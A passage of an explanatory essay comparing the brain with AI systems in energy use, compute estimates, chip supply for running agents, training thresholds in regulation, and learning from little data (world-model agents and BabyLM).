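The brain also saves energy because few of its neurons fire at once, whereas a GPU performs multiplications even when the values are zero. According to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026), the energy use of dense accelerators grows with the square of the number of neurons, while that of biological networks grows in proportion to the number.

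Finally, the brain saves power because its signals are weak, slow and imprecise. Neurons work at about 70 millivolts, compared with roughly one volt in a chip, and fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a processor's clock. Power rises in proportion to switching speed. By Cannell's calculation, an artificial brain that used 10 watts at 1 kilohertz would use 10 kilowatts at 1 megahertz and 10 megawatts at 1 gigahertz. Low precision saves power because a synapse represents a number by how many charged particles cross it, and each extra bit of precision multiplies the number of particles required.

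Even with these energy savings, the brain uses far more energy for communication than for computation. In a 2021 energy audit of the cortex, first circulated as *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Calvert assigned 0.1 watts to computation and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication, including spikes and the release of chemicals at synapses. Together these make up less than a fifth of the brain's 20 watts. Dividing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the 0.1 watts alone would overstate the brain's efficiency relative to a chip's, since a chip's power figure includes communication. The split also depends on what counts as computation, and Levy and Calvert's definition differs from those used in earlier audits.

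### What software can copy

Some of these savings are available on existing chips. Nvidia's Rubin hardware performs nearly nine times as many operations per joule at 4-bit precision as at 16-bit, so a learning method that tolerated low-precision numbers would use less energy per operation. Developers already use a coarse form of sparsity in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few blocks of a large network.

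*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) suggests another saving that would need no new hardware. Language models pass text through very large networks in one direction, whereas the brain's circuits feed back into themselves and can use the same neurons repeatedly. Engineers lack an efficient way to work out which earlier steps in such a loop contributed to a good result. If the brain has one, finding it would be the kind of algorithmic discovery that supporters of the efficiency argument expect.

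Other savings depend on the hardware. Chiel and colleagues expect sparse, event-driven computation to bring minimal benefit on GPUs. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons, are designed to benefit more. On Intel's Loihi 2, a circuit computes only when a spike arrives. SpiNNcloud builds machines whose many cores simulate neurons and exchange signals without waiting for one another, with dense connections nearby and sparse ones further away. Zador and colleagues call the energy savings on sparse tasks substantial, but neither they nor Chiel and colleagues report a measured comparison with a GPU. So the case that such chips could run a frontier model on less energy rests on design principles so far.

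Zador and colleagues also warn that pruning a dense model after training isn't enough, and that wider use will require algorithms written for spikes from the start. One compromise is to let each spike carry a several-bit number, which makes existing models easier to transfer. Another idea is to stack memory and processors in three dimensions. Dense arithmetic would overheat such a stack, but sparse arithmetic gives off less heat.

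Energy savings that require new chips don't add to the algorithmic overhang, and they would come only as fast as hardware improves. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI GPUs improves by about 40% a year. At that rate, a 50-fold gap would take almost 12 years to close.

### Energy per finished task

A person's 30 years of learning produce only one trained brain, but a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, so the training energy can be divided among all the model's users. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. A training run of 310 gigawatt-hours would come to 310 watt-hours for each of them, which a brain uses in about 15 hours. Experiments and abandoned models add to this. At the three companies for which Ostrovsky shows figures, the final training run accounts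 for less than a quarter of research computing. If energy use is proportional to computing, each user's share of the total would be what a brain uses in more than 60 hours.

Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in 108 seconds. If a person would need longer than that to write an equally good answer, the chatbot uses less energy. Its advantage is larger if we count the person's whole body, which uses around 100 watts.

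Ostrovsky estimates that one chatbot response takes around 10¹⁴ FLOP. In two minutes of writing, a brain would perform about 10¹⁷ FLOP at Carlsmith's central estimate, or about 10¹⁵ at the low figure of 10¹³ FLOP/s. The model therefore needs fewer operations than the person on either assumption. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the brain, which is also seeing, hearing and controlling a body during those two minutes. Still, for tasks that a chatbot does well, the brain's efficiency is little evidence that a trained model uses more computation than it needs. The case for a better algorithm is stronger for learning than for running a trained model.

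Agents use much more energy than chatbots. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison relayed an estimate from a heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that their daily use equalled about 4,400 typical queries. At 0.34 watt-hours per query, the figure OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in 2025, that is 1.5 kilowatt-hours, or about what three brains use in a day. If the agent does as much work in a day as three programmers would, it is roughly as energy-efficient as their brains.

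### Is the brain close to a physical limit?

Yudkowsky thinks brains are grossly inefficient, which implies that better hardware, as well as better software, could take AI far beyond them. Cannell disputes this. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, engineers, or an AI improving its own design, could keep making large hardware gains after matching it. But most of those gains will already have been made by the time AI reaches human level if the brain is near the physical limit, and a sudden takeoff is then less likely.

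Cannell argues that a reliable bit needs more energy than Landauer's minimum, which the previous section used to set a ceiling on the brain's computation. That minimum applies only when a switch takes unlimited time or fails half the time. A dependable switch needs up to about one electronvolt, some 50 times as much. Cannell then treats a wire or axon as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which must use this much energy to pass on a bit. For all the brain's wiring, at an average of 10 bits per second, this gives about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the signals can be less reliable. Cannell adds another 0.1 to 1 watt for synapses, assuming that the larger ones calculate with about eight bits of precision. By this estimate, the brain's actual power, which Cannell takes to be 10 watts, is within an order of magnitude or so of the minimum for a device of its size.

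Critics object that moving a bit doesn't erase it, so Landauer's minimum doesn't apply to wires, and that light can carry a signal with far less loss. Cannell replies that optical parts are too bulky for the short connections that fill a chip, and that superconducting wires are impractical. Communication may still require some minimum energy. Energy Daily reported on research into such lower bounds, and the researchers expect the same constraints to apply to neural circuits and electronic logic.

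Another objection is that physics permits reversible computing, in which a machine recovers the energy that represents a bit instead of turning it all into heat. Nobody has shown that this is practical at scale, but Cannell accepted that the claim should refer to the limits of conventional computation. The narrower claim still casts doubt on an AI quickly becoming a million times more efficient on ordinary chips, but it is much weaker evidence about what engineers could eventually build.

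Cannell also argued that a much smaller brain would overheat, using the formula for a body that loses heat by radiation. One critic pointed out that brains and chips lose most of their heat through contact with blood or coolant. Halving a device's size halves the length of its wires, and so its power. Its surface shrinks to a quarter, but heat has half as far to travel, so by this calculation the temperature stays the same. Cannell doubted this because a given flow of coolant can carry away only a limited amount of heat.

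Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) placed the brain much further from the limit. They calculated that a neuron uses more than 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy for the signal processing it performs, and attributed 99.998% of the energy use to communication. Their result differs from Cannell's largely because they chose a different minimum. Cannell's minimum includes the energy needed for wires and reliability, while Levy and colleagues compare the neuron with an ideal device that uses no energy for either.

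The most important objection for algorithms is that physics limits the energy per operation but not the number of operations a task requires. A program that reached the same answer in a thousandth of the steps would save energy on any hardware. Cannell believes that evolution refined the brain's software as thoroughly as its hardware, but calls this argument "softer and less quantitative". If Cannell is right only about the hardware, the brain's low power use is weaker evidence for an unusually good algorithm, because efficient hardware explains much of that low power use.

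### What the electricity would cost

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that advanced AI on present chips would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. Chiel and colleagues, who include Coggan, explain that the calculation drew on the Blue Brain Project, a detailed simulation of mouse brain tissue. It therefore estimates the energy needed to imitate the brain's biology, not the energy a machine would need to do the brain's job.

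Byrnes has replied to such arguments that even if a brain-like algorithm used 10,000 times the brain's power, its electricity would cost less than the local minimum wage. That much power, 200 kilowatts, would cost 16 to 40 dollars an hour at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the range Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4. Byrnes's comparison therefore holds only where electricity is cheap or the minimum wage is high.

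But 10,000 is a pessimistic multiple. At Sharma's sustained 10¹² FLOP per joule, a system that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use 8 to 20 cents' worth of electricity an hour, and one that needed 10¹⁷ would use 8 to 20 dollars' worth. Only the highest estimates of the brain's compute would make electricity prohibitively expensive. Scaled up to a whole brain, the seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would take two gigawatts for a single agent. At more moderate estimates, the chips cost more than the electricity. Epoch AI puts the total cost of training Grok 4 at 490 million dollars, and at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for only 5 to 13% of that.

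## How large would the gain be under low, middle and high brain estimates?

A brain's lifetime compute is its estimated FLOP/s multiplied by the number of seconds a person spends growing up, about one billion for 30 years. Low, middle and high brain estimates of 10¹³, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s give lifetime totals of 10²², 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If a machine could learn as much as a person does with that much compute, the gain over present methods would be a present model's training compute divided by the lifetime total.

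The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing this by the low, middle and high lifetime totals gives gains of 50,000, 500 and 5. Companies have trained newer models but rarely disclose the compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, calls on them to publish it for each model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, though there was little data on closed models after early 2025. If that growth continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would be seven to ten times the size of Grok 4's, and all three gains would rise by the same factor.

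Only the lowest estimate fits Byrnes's forecast of less than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain uses a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute while a person grows up. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it uses five times GPT-4's training compute, so a learning algorithm as good as the brain's would have been too expensive to train on GPT-4's budget in 2022.

As with the energy comparison, these ratios measure an efficiency gain only if the two learners end up equally able, which Grok 4 and a person don't. Differences in ability could cancel out the factor of 5 or make it several times larger. They could much less easily account for a factor of 50,000, but that factor depends on the lowest brain estimate.

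### The lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra (2020) used the same quantity in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy on when AI might transform the economy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI, basing each of several possible answers on a quantity from biology. Under the lifetime anchor, training takes roughly as much computation as a child's brain performs before adulthood, or about 10²⁴ FLOP at Carlsmith's central estimate. Under the evolution anchor, it takes as much as all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only about 5% of the total weight and gave most of the rest to answers that required far more compute.

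Developers have since trained models with far more compute than the anchor. GPT-4's training compute was 20 times 10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 4's exceeded even the 10²⁶ FLOP corresponding to the high brain estimate. Neither model could do everything that a person can, so a lifetime's worth of compute was not enough with the methods those companies used. This is evidence against the anchor as a forecast about LLMs, but not against Byrnes, who expects a different algorithm to make better use of the same compute.

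Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that brains and designed programs use computation so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. This objection applies equally to the gains calculated above. A brain's lifetime compute would be enough for a program that used its operations as well as a brain does, but another program might need more or less.

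Even so, how easily researchers could search for a better algorithm depends on which brain estimate is right, since they would probably have to try many ideas at something like full scale. Byrnes noted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that anyone could rent eight of Nvidia's A100 accelerators for less than 10 dollars an hour in 2023. At 40% of their rated speed, those eight chips supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One upbringing would therefore cost under 30,000 dollars at the low brain estimate, under 3 million at the middle one and under 300 million at the high one. A university group could afford dozens of failed attempts at the low price and a start-up could afford a few at the middle price, but only the richest companies could afford even one at the high price.

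### How many agents could existing chips run?

The number of agents that the world's chips could run at human speed is

agents = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation ÷ brain FLOP/s

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip sustains in practice. The brain estimate is in the denominator of both this formula and the formula for the gain, so a brain estimate 100 times higher makes both the population and the gain 100 times smaller.

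Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rate as 1,979 trillion operations per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is double its 16-bit rate. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running, assuming a chip takes three months to install.

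The total has grown quickly since. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would bring 16 million chips to 53 million by the end of 2026. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that slower rate, about 40 million chips would be running. A round figure of 50 million chips gives a peak of 10²³ FLOP/s. If the chips sustain 30% of that, about 3 × 10²² FLOP/s is usable worldwide.

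| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime compute (FLOP) | Gain over Grok 4's training run | H100-equivalents needed to train in 90 days | Agents the world's chips could run, counting arithmetic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 | 2 | 3 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 | 200 | 30 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 | 20,000 | 300,000 |

Byrnes expects that there will eventually be enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level agents. This is consistent with his upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per agent, at which the stock of chips in late 2026 could run 300 million. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the same chips could run 30 million. If the stock keeps tripling each year, that number would reach 100 million in little more than a year. Starting from 300,000 agents, it would take more than five years. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last that long, because spending on AI chips and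 data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

The calculation also assumes that every chip would switch to the new agents, but the chips are already in use. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Owners would switch their chips only if the new agents earned more than the work they replaced. One company could still run a large number of agents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Under the same assumptions, these chips could run 100 million agents at the low brain estimate, a million at the middle one and 10,000 at the high one.

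Shiller also estimates that there will be hundreds of millions of person-like AI systems by the early 2030s, and thinks demand will limit their number more than compute will. But he counts an AI companion as one individual even if its user talks to it for only ten minutes a day. The table is for agents that think around the clock, and each of those needs much more hardware than such a companion.

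### Memory

The chips that run an agent must store its weights as well as do its arithmetic. If a brain-like system needed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it would take up 100 terabytes and fill 500 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each. If it needed only 100 gigabytes, which Byrnes now gives as an upper limit on what a person has learned, it would fit on one chip.

The number of agents that the world's AI chips could hold also depends on how much memory each agent needs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and newer chips have about as much per H100-equivalent. Google's TPU v7, for example, has 192 gigabytes and counts as 2.3 H100s. The world's stock of 50 million H100-equivalents therefore has about four million terabytes. At one byte per synapse, or 100 terabytes per agent, that is enough for 40,000 agents, whichever estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is right. At 100 gigabytes per agent,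 it is enough for 40 million.

If the brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, memory limits therefore cut the number of agents from 3 billion to 40 million. Byrnes's hundreds of millions of agents would fit if each needed 10 gigabytes, his earlier figure, but not if each needed 100, unless they shared memory or kept part of it elsewhere. If most of what a person knows is unused at any moment, as he argues, a data centre could keep most of an agent's knowledge in cheaper, slower storage and load it when needed. How well that would work depends on how often an agent needs knowledge it hasn't used lately, which nobody can know before the algorithm exists.

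Today's LLMs avoid most of this problem because a server can load one set of weights and use it for many conversations at once. Each conversation needs separate space only for its own text. This works because the weights stay fixed after training. A brain-like agent would keep learning, and learning changes a brain's synapses. Two copies that spent a month in different jobs would end up with different weights, so the server would have to store both sets.

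Separate weights also slow the chip down. Cannell, whom Byrnes quotes, estimated that a 2022 GPU can do about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. Using each fetched weight for hundreds of conversations keeps the arithmetic units busy. For an agent with private weights, the chip may fetch a one-byte weight and use it for only one multiplication and one addition. It then does two operations in the time available for 1,000, so utilisation falls from 30% to 0.2%. Utilisation could be higher if the agent used the same weights for many calculations at once, as image-recognition networks do.

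The agents could share some of their weights. They could all use one fixed network and store only their own changes to it. Engineers already train small add-ons to fixed LLMs, but no one knows whether years of learning on the job would fit in one. If each agent's changes took up one gigabyte, the world's chips could hold nearly four billion sets. The developer could also merge what the agents had learned into one new set of weights, which Byrnes lists among the advantages that AI would have over people.

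Forecasters increasingly count memory as well as arithmetic. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, uses memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, to estimate how many research agents a company could run. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by memory, chip-to-chip links and FLOP/s. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, on this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Memory limits are therefore loosening faster than the FLOP/s figures suggest, at least for LLM agents that share their weights.

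### Sparse connections

The low brain estimates don't count computation for idle synapses or for pairs of neurons that have no connection. GPUs are bad at skipping this work because their fastest circuits multiply whole blocks of numbers in a fixed pattern, including the zeros. To skip the zeros, a program has to keep a list of where the other numbers are and fetch them from scattered places. Memory delivers data in chunks of many bytes, so most of each chunk goes unused.

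Suppose one in ten of the possible connections within a patch of cortex exists. Storing the patch as a dense block then takes ten entries per real synapse, or 10¹⁵ entries for a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses. Processing every entry 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is the high brain estimate. The extra operations needed to copy the brain's wiring directly onto a GPU could therefore erase the whole difference between the top and bottom rows of the table.

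Byrnes would reply, as he does about simulating neurons, that a programmer who understands the brain's algorithm doesn't need to copy its wiring. But the low estimates apply to existing chips only if programmers can write that algorithm as dense arithmetic. They can for image recognition, which dense networks do well on GPUs, but there is no example yet for whatever lets people learn from little experience.

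### Training compared with running

Byrnes points out a puzzling difference between brains and AI in how much compute it takes to learn a job, relative to doing it for a year. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much compute as one year of the engineer's work, because a brain computes at about the same rate whether it is learning or working. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put this ratio for AI at "several hundred million", which Byrnes thinks he extrapolated from language models.

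The ratio for an LLM follows from the way it learns. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP for each token. Training takes about 6N, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how to change each parameter. A model that trains on D tokens and then handles T tokens in a year of work has a ratio of

training ÷ one year of running = 6ND ÷ 2NT = 3D ÷ T

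At Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in about 5 million tokens in a 2,000-hour working year. An LLM that worked at that pace would have a ratio of about 6 million if it had trained on 10 trillion tokens, and about 60 million if it had trained on 100 trillion. Agents that write out long chains of reasoning handle many more tokens in a year, which lowers the ratio. Karnofsky's figure was for future systems with much larger training runs. Nearly all of the difference from the human ratio comes from the amount of training data, because a person's 20 years of experience are only 20 times one year's.

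One explanation for the gap is that people die before their brains are fully trained. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, has argued from the scaling laws for language models that a network as large as the brain would ideally train for millions of years. Early humans would have died of other causes long before then, so evolution produced a learner that stops far short of its potential. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. He thinks the brain's memory capacity is smaller than the argument needs, and that people's skills level off with practice in a way that doesn't suggest a barely trained network. He also sees no reason why the cortex should obey scaling laws measured on LLMs. He attributes the gap mostly to different algorithms having different ratios.

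The ratio determines how many agents a developer could run on the day training ends. Hardware that completes a 30-year upbringing in 90 days computes about 120 times as fast as one brain, so it could run about 120 agents at human speed. If training took only two weeks, as Byrnes expects, the hardware could run about 800. These numbers are the same for all three brain estimates, because a higher estimate raises the compute needed for training and for running by the same factor. With a ratio of 300 million, hardware that had trained a model in 90 days could run more than a billion copies. A brain-like learner would take little compute to train, but to run millions of them, a developer would need many more chips than it used for training.

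### Who could train such a system?

At the low estimate, two H100s could train a human-level system in 90 days, and ten could do it in less than three weeks. Regulators have no practical way to watch every group with access to ten chips, and they would have to watch gaming computers as well. Byrnes reported that Nvidia had sold about 130,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards by early 2023, apparently most of them to individuals. Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents excludes these cards because it covers only dedicated AI accelerators.

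Rules triggered by a model's training compute would miss such a system. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A training run of 10²² FLOP is a thousand times too small for the first and ten thousand times too small for the second. Lowering the thresholds to 10²² would also cover many harmless models, since GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020.

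At the middle estimate, a group would need about 200 H100s for 90 days. Many universities and start-ups could rent that many, and the run would be only a tenth of the size that triggers the European presumption. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, so a rule that made them identify such customers might detect the run, even though a list of giant data centres would not.

The high estimate requires about 20,000 H100s for 90 days. The run would draw more than 20 megawatts, at the power OpenAI's data centres used per H100-equivalent in 2025, and would reach California's threshold. Those able to do it would mostly be large companies and governments. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States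 since 2022 and about 10% to China. An agreement between a few companies and two governments could therefore cover most of the hardware.

Even at the low estimate, running millions of agents would take large data centres. A group with ten H100s has 800 gigabytes of memory, enough for eight agents that each need 100 gigabytes of their own. Byrnes disagrees with people who find this reassuring because responsible companies would have far more agents, and more capable ones, than a careless hobbyist. He argues that one or a few systems as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann could probably create and release a deadly new virus, whether or not anyone else has better systems. The large companies might also fail to use their advantage for defence, much as governments have failed to ban risky virus research.

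Byrnes makes a similar point about rules that restrict training AI systems but not running them. If the ratio of training to running compute turned out to be hundreds of millions after all, only a few closely watched companies could train such a system from scratch. But Byrnes expects the weights to leak eventually, and other groups could then adapt the system with far less compute than the original training took.

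The brain estimate also affects whether finding the algorithm early would be safer. Sam Altman argued in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff, because fewer chips would exist when the algorithm was found. Byrnes answers that the world already has more than enough chips. That is right at the low estimate, where even the chips of 2023 could have run a huge number of agents. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the chips of late 2026 could run only 300,000 agents, and that number would triple with each year that the stock of chips tripled. Most of the overhang Altman worried about would then have yet to build up.

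## How close have machines come to learning from as little data as people?

*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) estimates that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. That adds up to 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which researchers usually round to 100 million, or 130 million tokens at about 1.3 tokens per word. Developers trained well-known open models of 2024 and 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout, on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or 115,000 to 300,000 times as many.

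A learner who takes 30 hours of driving lessons at an average of 30 miles an hour covers 900 miles. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. Waymo's cars have therefore driven about 220,000 times as far as the learner, and Tesla's about 11 million times as far.

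Bouchard put AlphaStar's practice at the video game StarCraft II at 60,000 years. The LessWrong essay calculates a lower figure from AlphaStar's published training speed: 13,300 years of self-play, after the program had imitated 18 years' worth of human games. Bouchard's professional had practiced for 23 years, so the lower figure reduces the ratio of machine to human practice from more than 2,500 to about 580.

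These ratios describe how much data developers used, which may be far more than they needed. Waymo's mileage, for example, includes ordinary taxi service. The gap between machines and people has grown for text because it was easy to obtain. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers a contest first held in 2023, put the gap at three to four orders of magnitude, and it is now about five orders of magnitude. Experiments that deliberately limit the data are a better guide to what machines can do with little of it.

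### What people bring to a new task

The LessWrong essay argues that most of these comparisons are unfair because they compare a network that starts from random settings with a person who has spent years seeing, moving and talking. On this view, a teenager's 30 hours of lessons are the last step in nearly two decades of training.

In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues measured the effect of such knowledge by removing the clues that people use to make sense of a simple platform game. In one version, plain blocks replaced the meaningful objects. In others, background textures hid the ladders, things with the same function looked different, or the whole game was rotated 90 degrees. Several of these changes slowed players down a lot. When the researchers hid the main clues about objects all at once, players' finishing time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at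 random, and many said they had fallen back on memorising moves. The team also tested a learning program on a smaller, similar game. Removing most of the clues made little difference to the program because it had never relied on them.

In this game, knowledge about objects made people at least ten times faster. The full effect is probably larger, since even the hardest version let players use their eyesight, their sense of space and their expectation that objects continue to exist. Still, a factor of ten is small compared with 100,000. The experiment also doesn't show whether players had learned this knowledge or were born with it.

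### How a world model turns little experience into much practice

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, such as points in a game, and usually needs an enormous number of tries. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next if the program takes a given action. The program can then do most of its practice on these predictions instead of in the actual game.

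Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, tested such a program on Atari 100k, a set of 26 old video games. The program gets 100,000 decisions in each game, or about two hours of play, and starts with no knowledge of any of them. It learns as follows:

1. One network compresses the images on the screen into a list of numbers, called the state.
2. Another takes a state and an action, and predicts the next state and the points gained.
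3. Two more networks suggest promising actions and estimate how many points the rest of the game will bring.
4. Before each move, the program picks eight or fewer actions and tries them out in its predictions, using 16 imagined steps. It then plays the one that looks best.
5. It stores what really happened. Later it returns to the stored moments, searches again with its improved networks, and trains on the new answers.

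The value of a situation comes from these imagined sequences. If a sequence runs for H steps, predicts rewards r₀, r₁ and so on, and ends in state s, its estimate is

value = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rᴴ₋₁ + γᴴV(s)

Here V(s) is the network's estimate of the points still to come, and γ is 0.997, so later points count slightly less. The program averages the estimates from all the sequences in a search. Errors in the predictions add up along a sequence, so early in training, and for recent experience, the program relies on the points it actually scored.

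Under the published settings, the program trains once per real decision, each time on 256 stored moments, so it revisits each moment about 256 times on average. If each visit includes a search of 16 steps, every real decision leads to about 4,000 imagined steps, and two hours of play become more than 7,000 hours of practice.

Wang and colleagues score each game on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. The program's mean score was 2.43 and its median 1.29. A few very high scores, such as nearly 14 in Breakout, raise the mean. The program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, mostly ones that reward quick reactions with frequent points. It did very badly in games where points are rare and a player has to explore. In the detective game Private Eye, it got about 100 points, against nearly 70,000 for the human player. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road,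 it scored nothing. The program had to discover the aim of such games by chance, while people can guess it from what they see.

Training took a modest amount of computation. Wang and colleagues report that another task, making a simulated two-legged figure run, took 2.7 hours of training per 100,000 steps on a server with eight RTX 3090 gaming cards. That is roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at the cards' standard peak rate. In two hours, a brain performs 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at Carlsmith's central estimate and 7 × 10¹⁶ at the low estimate of 10¹³ FLOP/s. So unless the low estimate is right, learning one narrow task from little data doesn't require vastly more computation than a brain performs.

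Minecraft is much harder, because players explore a different world each time and must gather materials and make a series of tools to get a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds without human examples or a planned series of lessons. Every copy its developers trained found one within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Experienced players take around 20 minutes, excluding the time they spent learning the game.

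Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing and never played the game during training (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete tasks such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions, starting from moments in the recordings and reinforcing the actions that turned out better than expected.

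In 1,000 tests of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7% of the tests. An earlier OpenAI program that learned by imitation from 270,000 hours of video rarely got beyond making sticks. With the players' actions for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of recordings, Dreamer 4 got most of the benefit of having them for all. This suggests that a machine could learn a lot from ordinary video, much as people learn by watching. But Dreamer 4 had skilled players' examples to learn from and, during the tests, a fixed list of tasks leading up to the diamond. Its memory of the game reached back less than 10 seconds.

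Dreamer 4 has two billion parameters, and Hafner and colleagues trained models of this size on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p accelerators. Even 256 of these chips have a peak rate of about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 120 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain.

### Learning language from a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge asks teams to train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited each model to about ten passes through its text. The challenge is now in its fourth round, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track that adds Dutch and Chinese.

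These models learn grammar well. In one test, a model is given two nearly identical sentences and should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on this test as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The models still fell short of people on a broader set of language-understanding tasks, and they were well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation. Progress had also slowed, as no entry to the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' own models, which used the previous year's winning design.

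The 2026 results show the same pattern. In September, an autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine took first place on the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* how the system read the literature, devised methods and ran the experiments itself. Its model averaged 42.25 over nine measures, against 41.80 for the best model from another team and 37.38 for the organisers' GPT-2 baseline, which is based on a 2019 design. The leading models chose the grammatical sentence 67 to 73% of the time, but they scored 36 to 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that, with 100 million words, the best score on a test of basic world knowledge was 59.54%, where guessing gives 50%.

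So current methods can learn most of the grammar, but little of the common sense, from about as many words as a child encounters. One possible reason is that text is a poor source of common sense for a learner that has never handled an object. Another is that these models use very little compute. The organisers' 2025 model for the larger track has about 120 million parameters and trains on 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even at the low estimate, a brain performs at least 3,000 times as much computation in 12 years. BabyLM models get about as many words as a child but use far less computation, so their results don't show how much today's methods could learn from those words with as much compute as a brain uses.

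### Learning from a few examples

Once trained, a large language model can learn new things quickly. It can often use a new notation after seeing one example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the instructions once. This is called in-context learning. The model's parameters stay the same, but the examples or instructions in its input change how it processes what follows.

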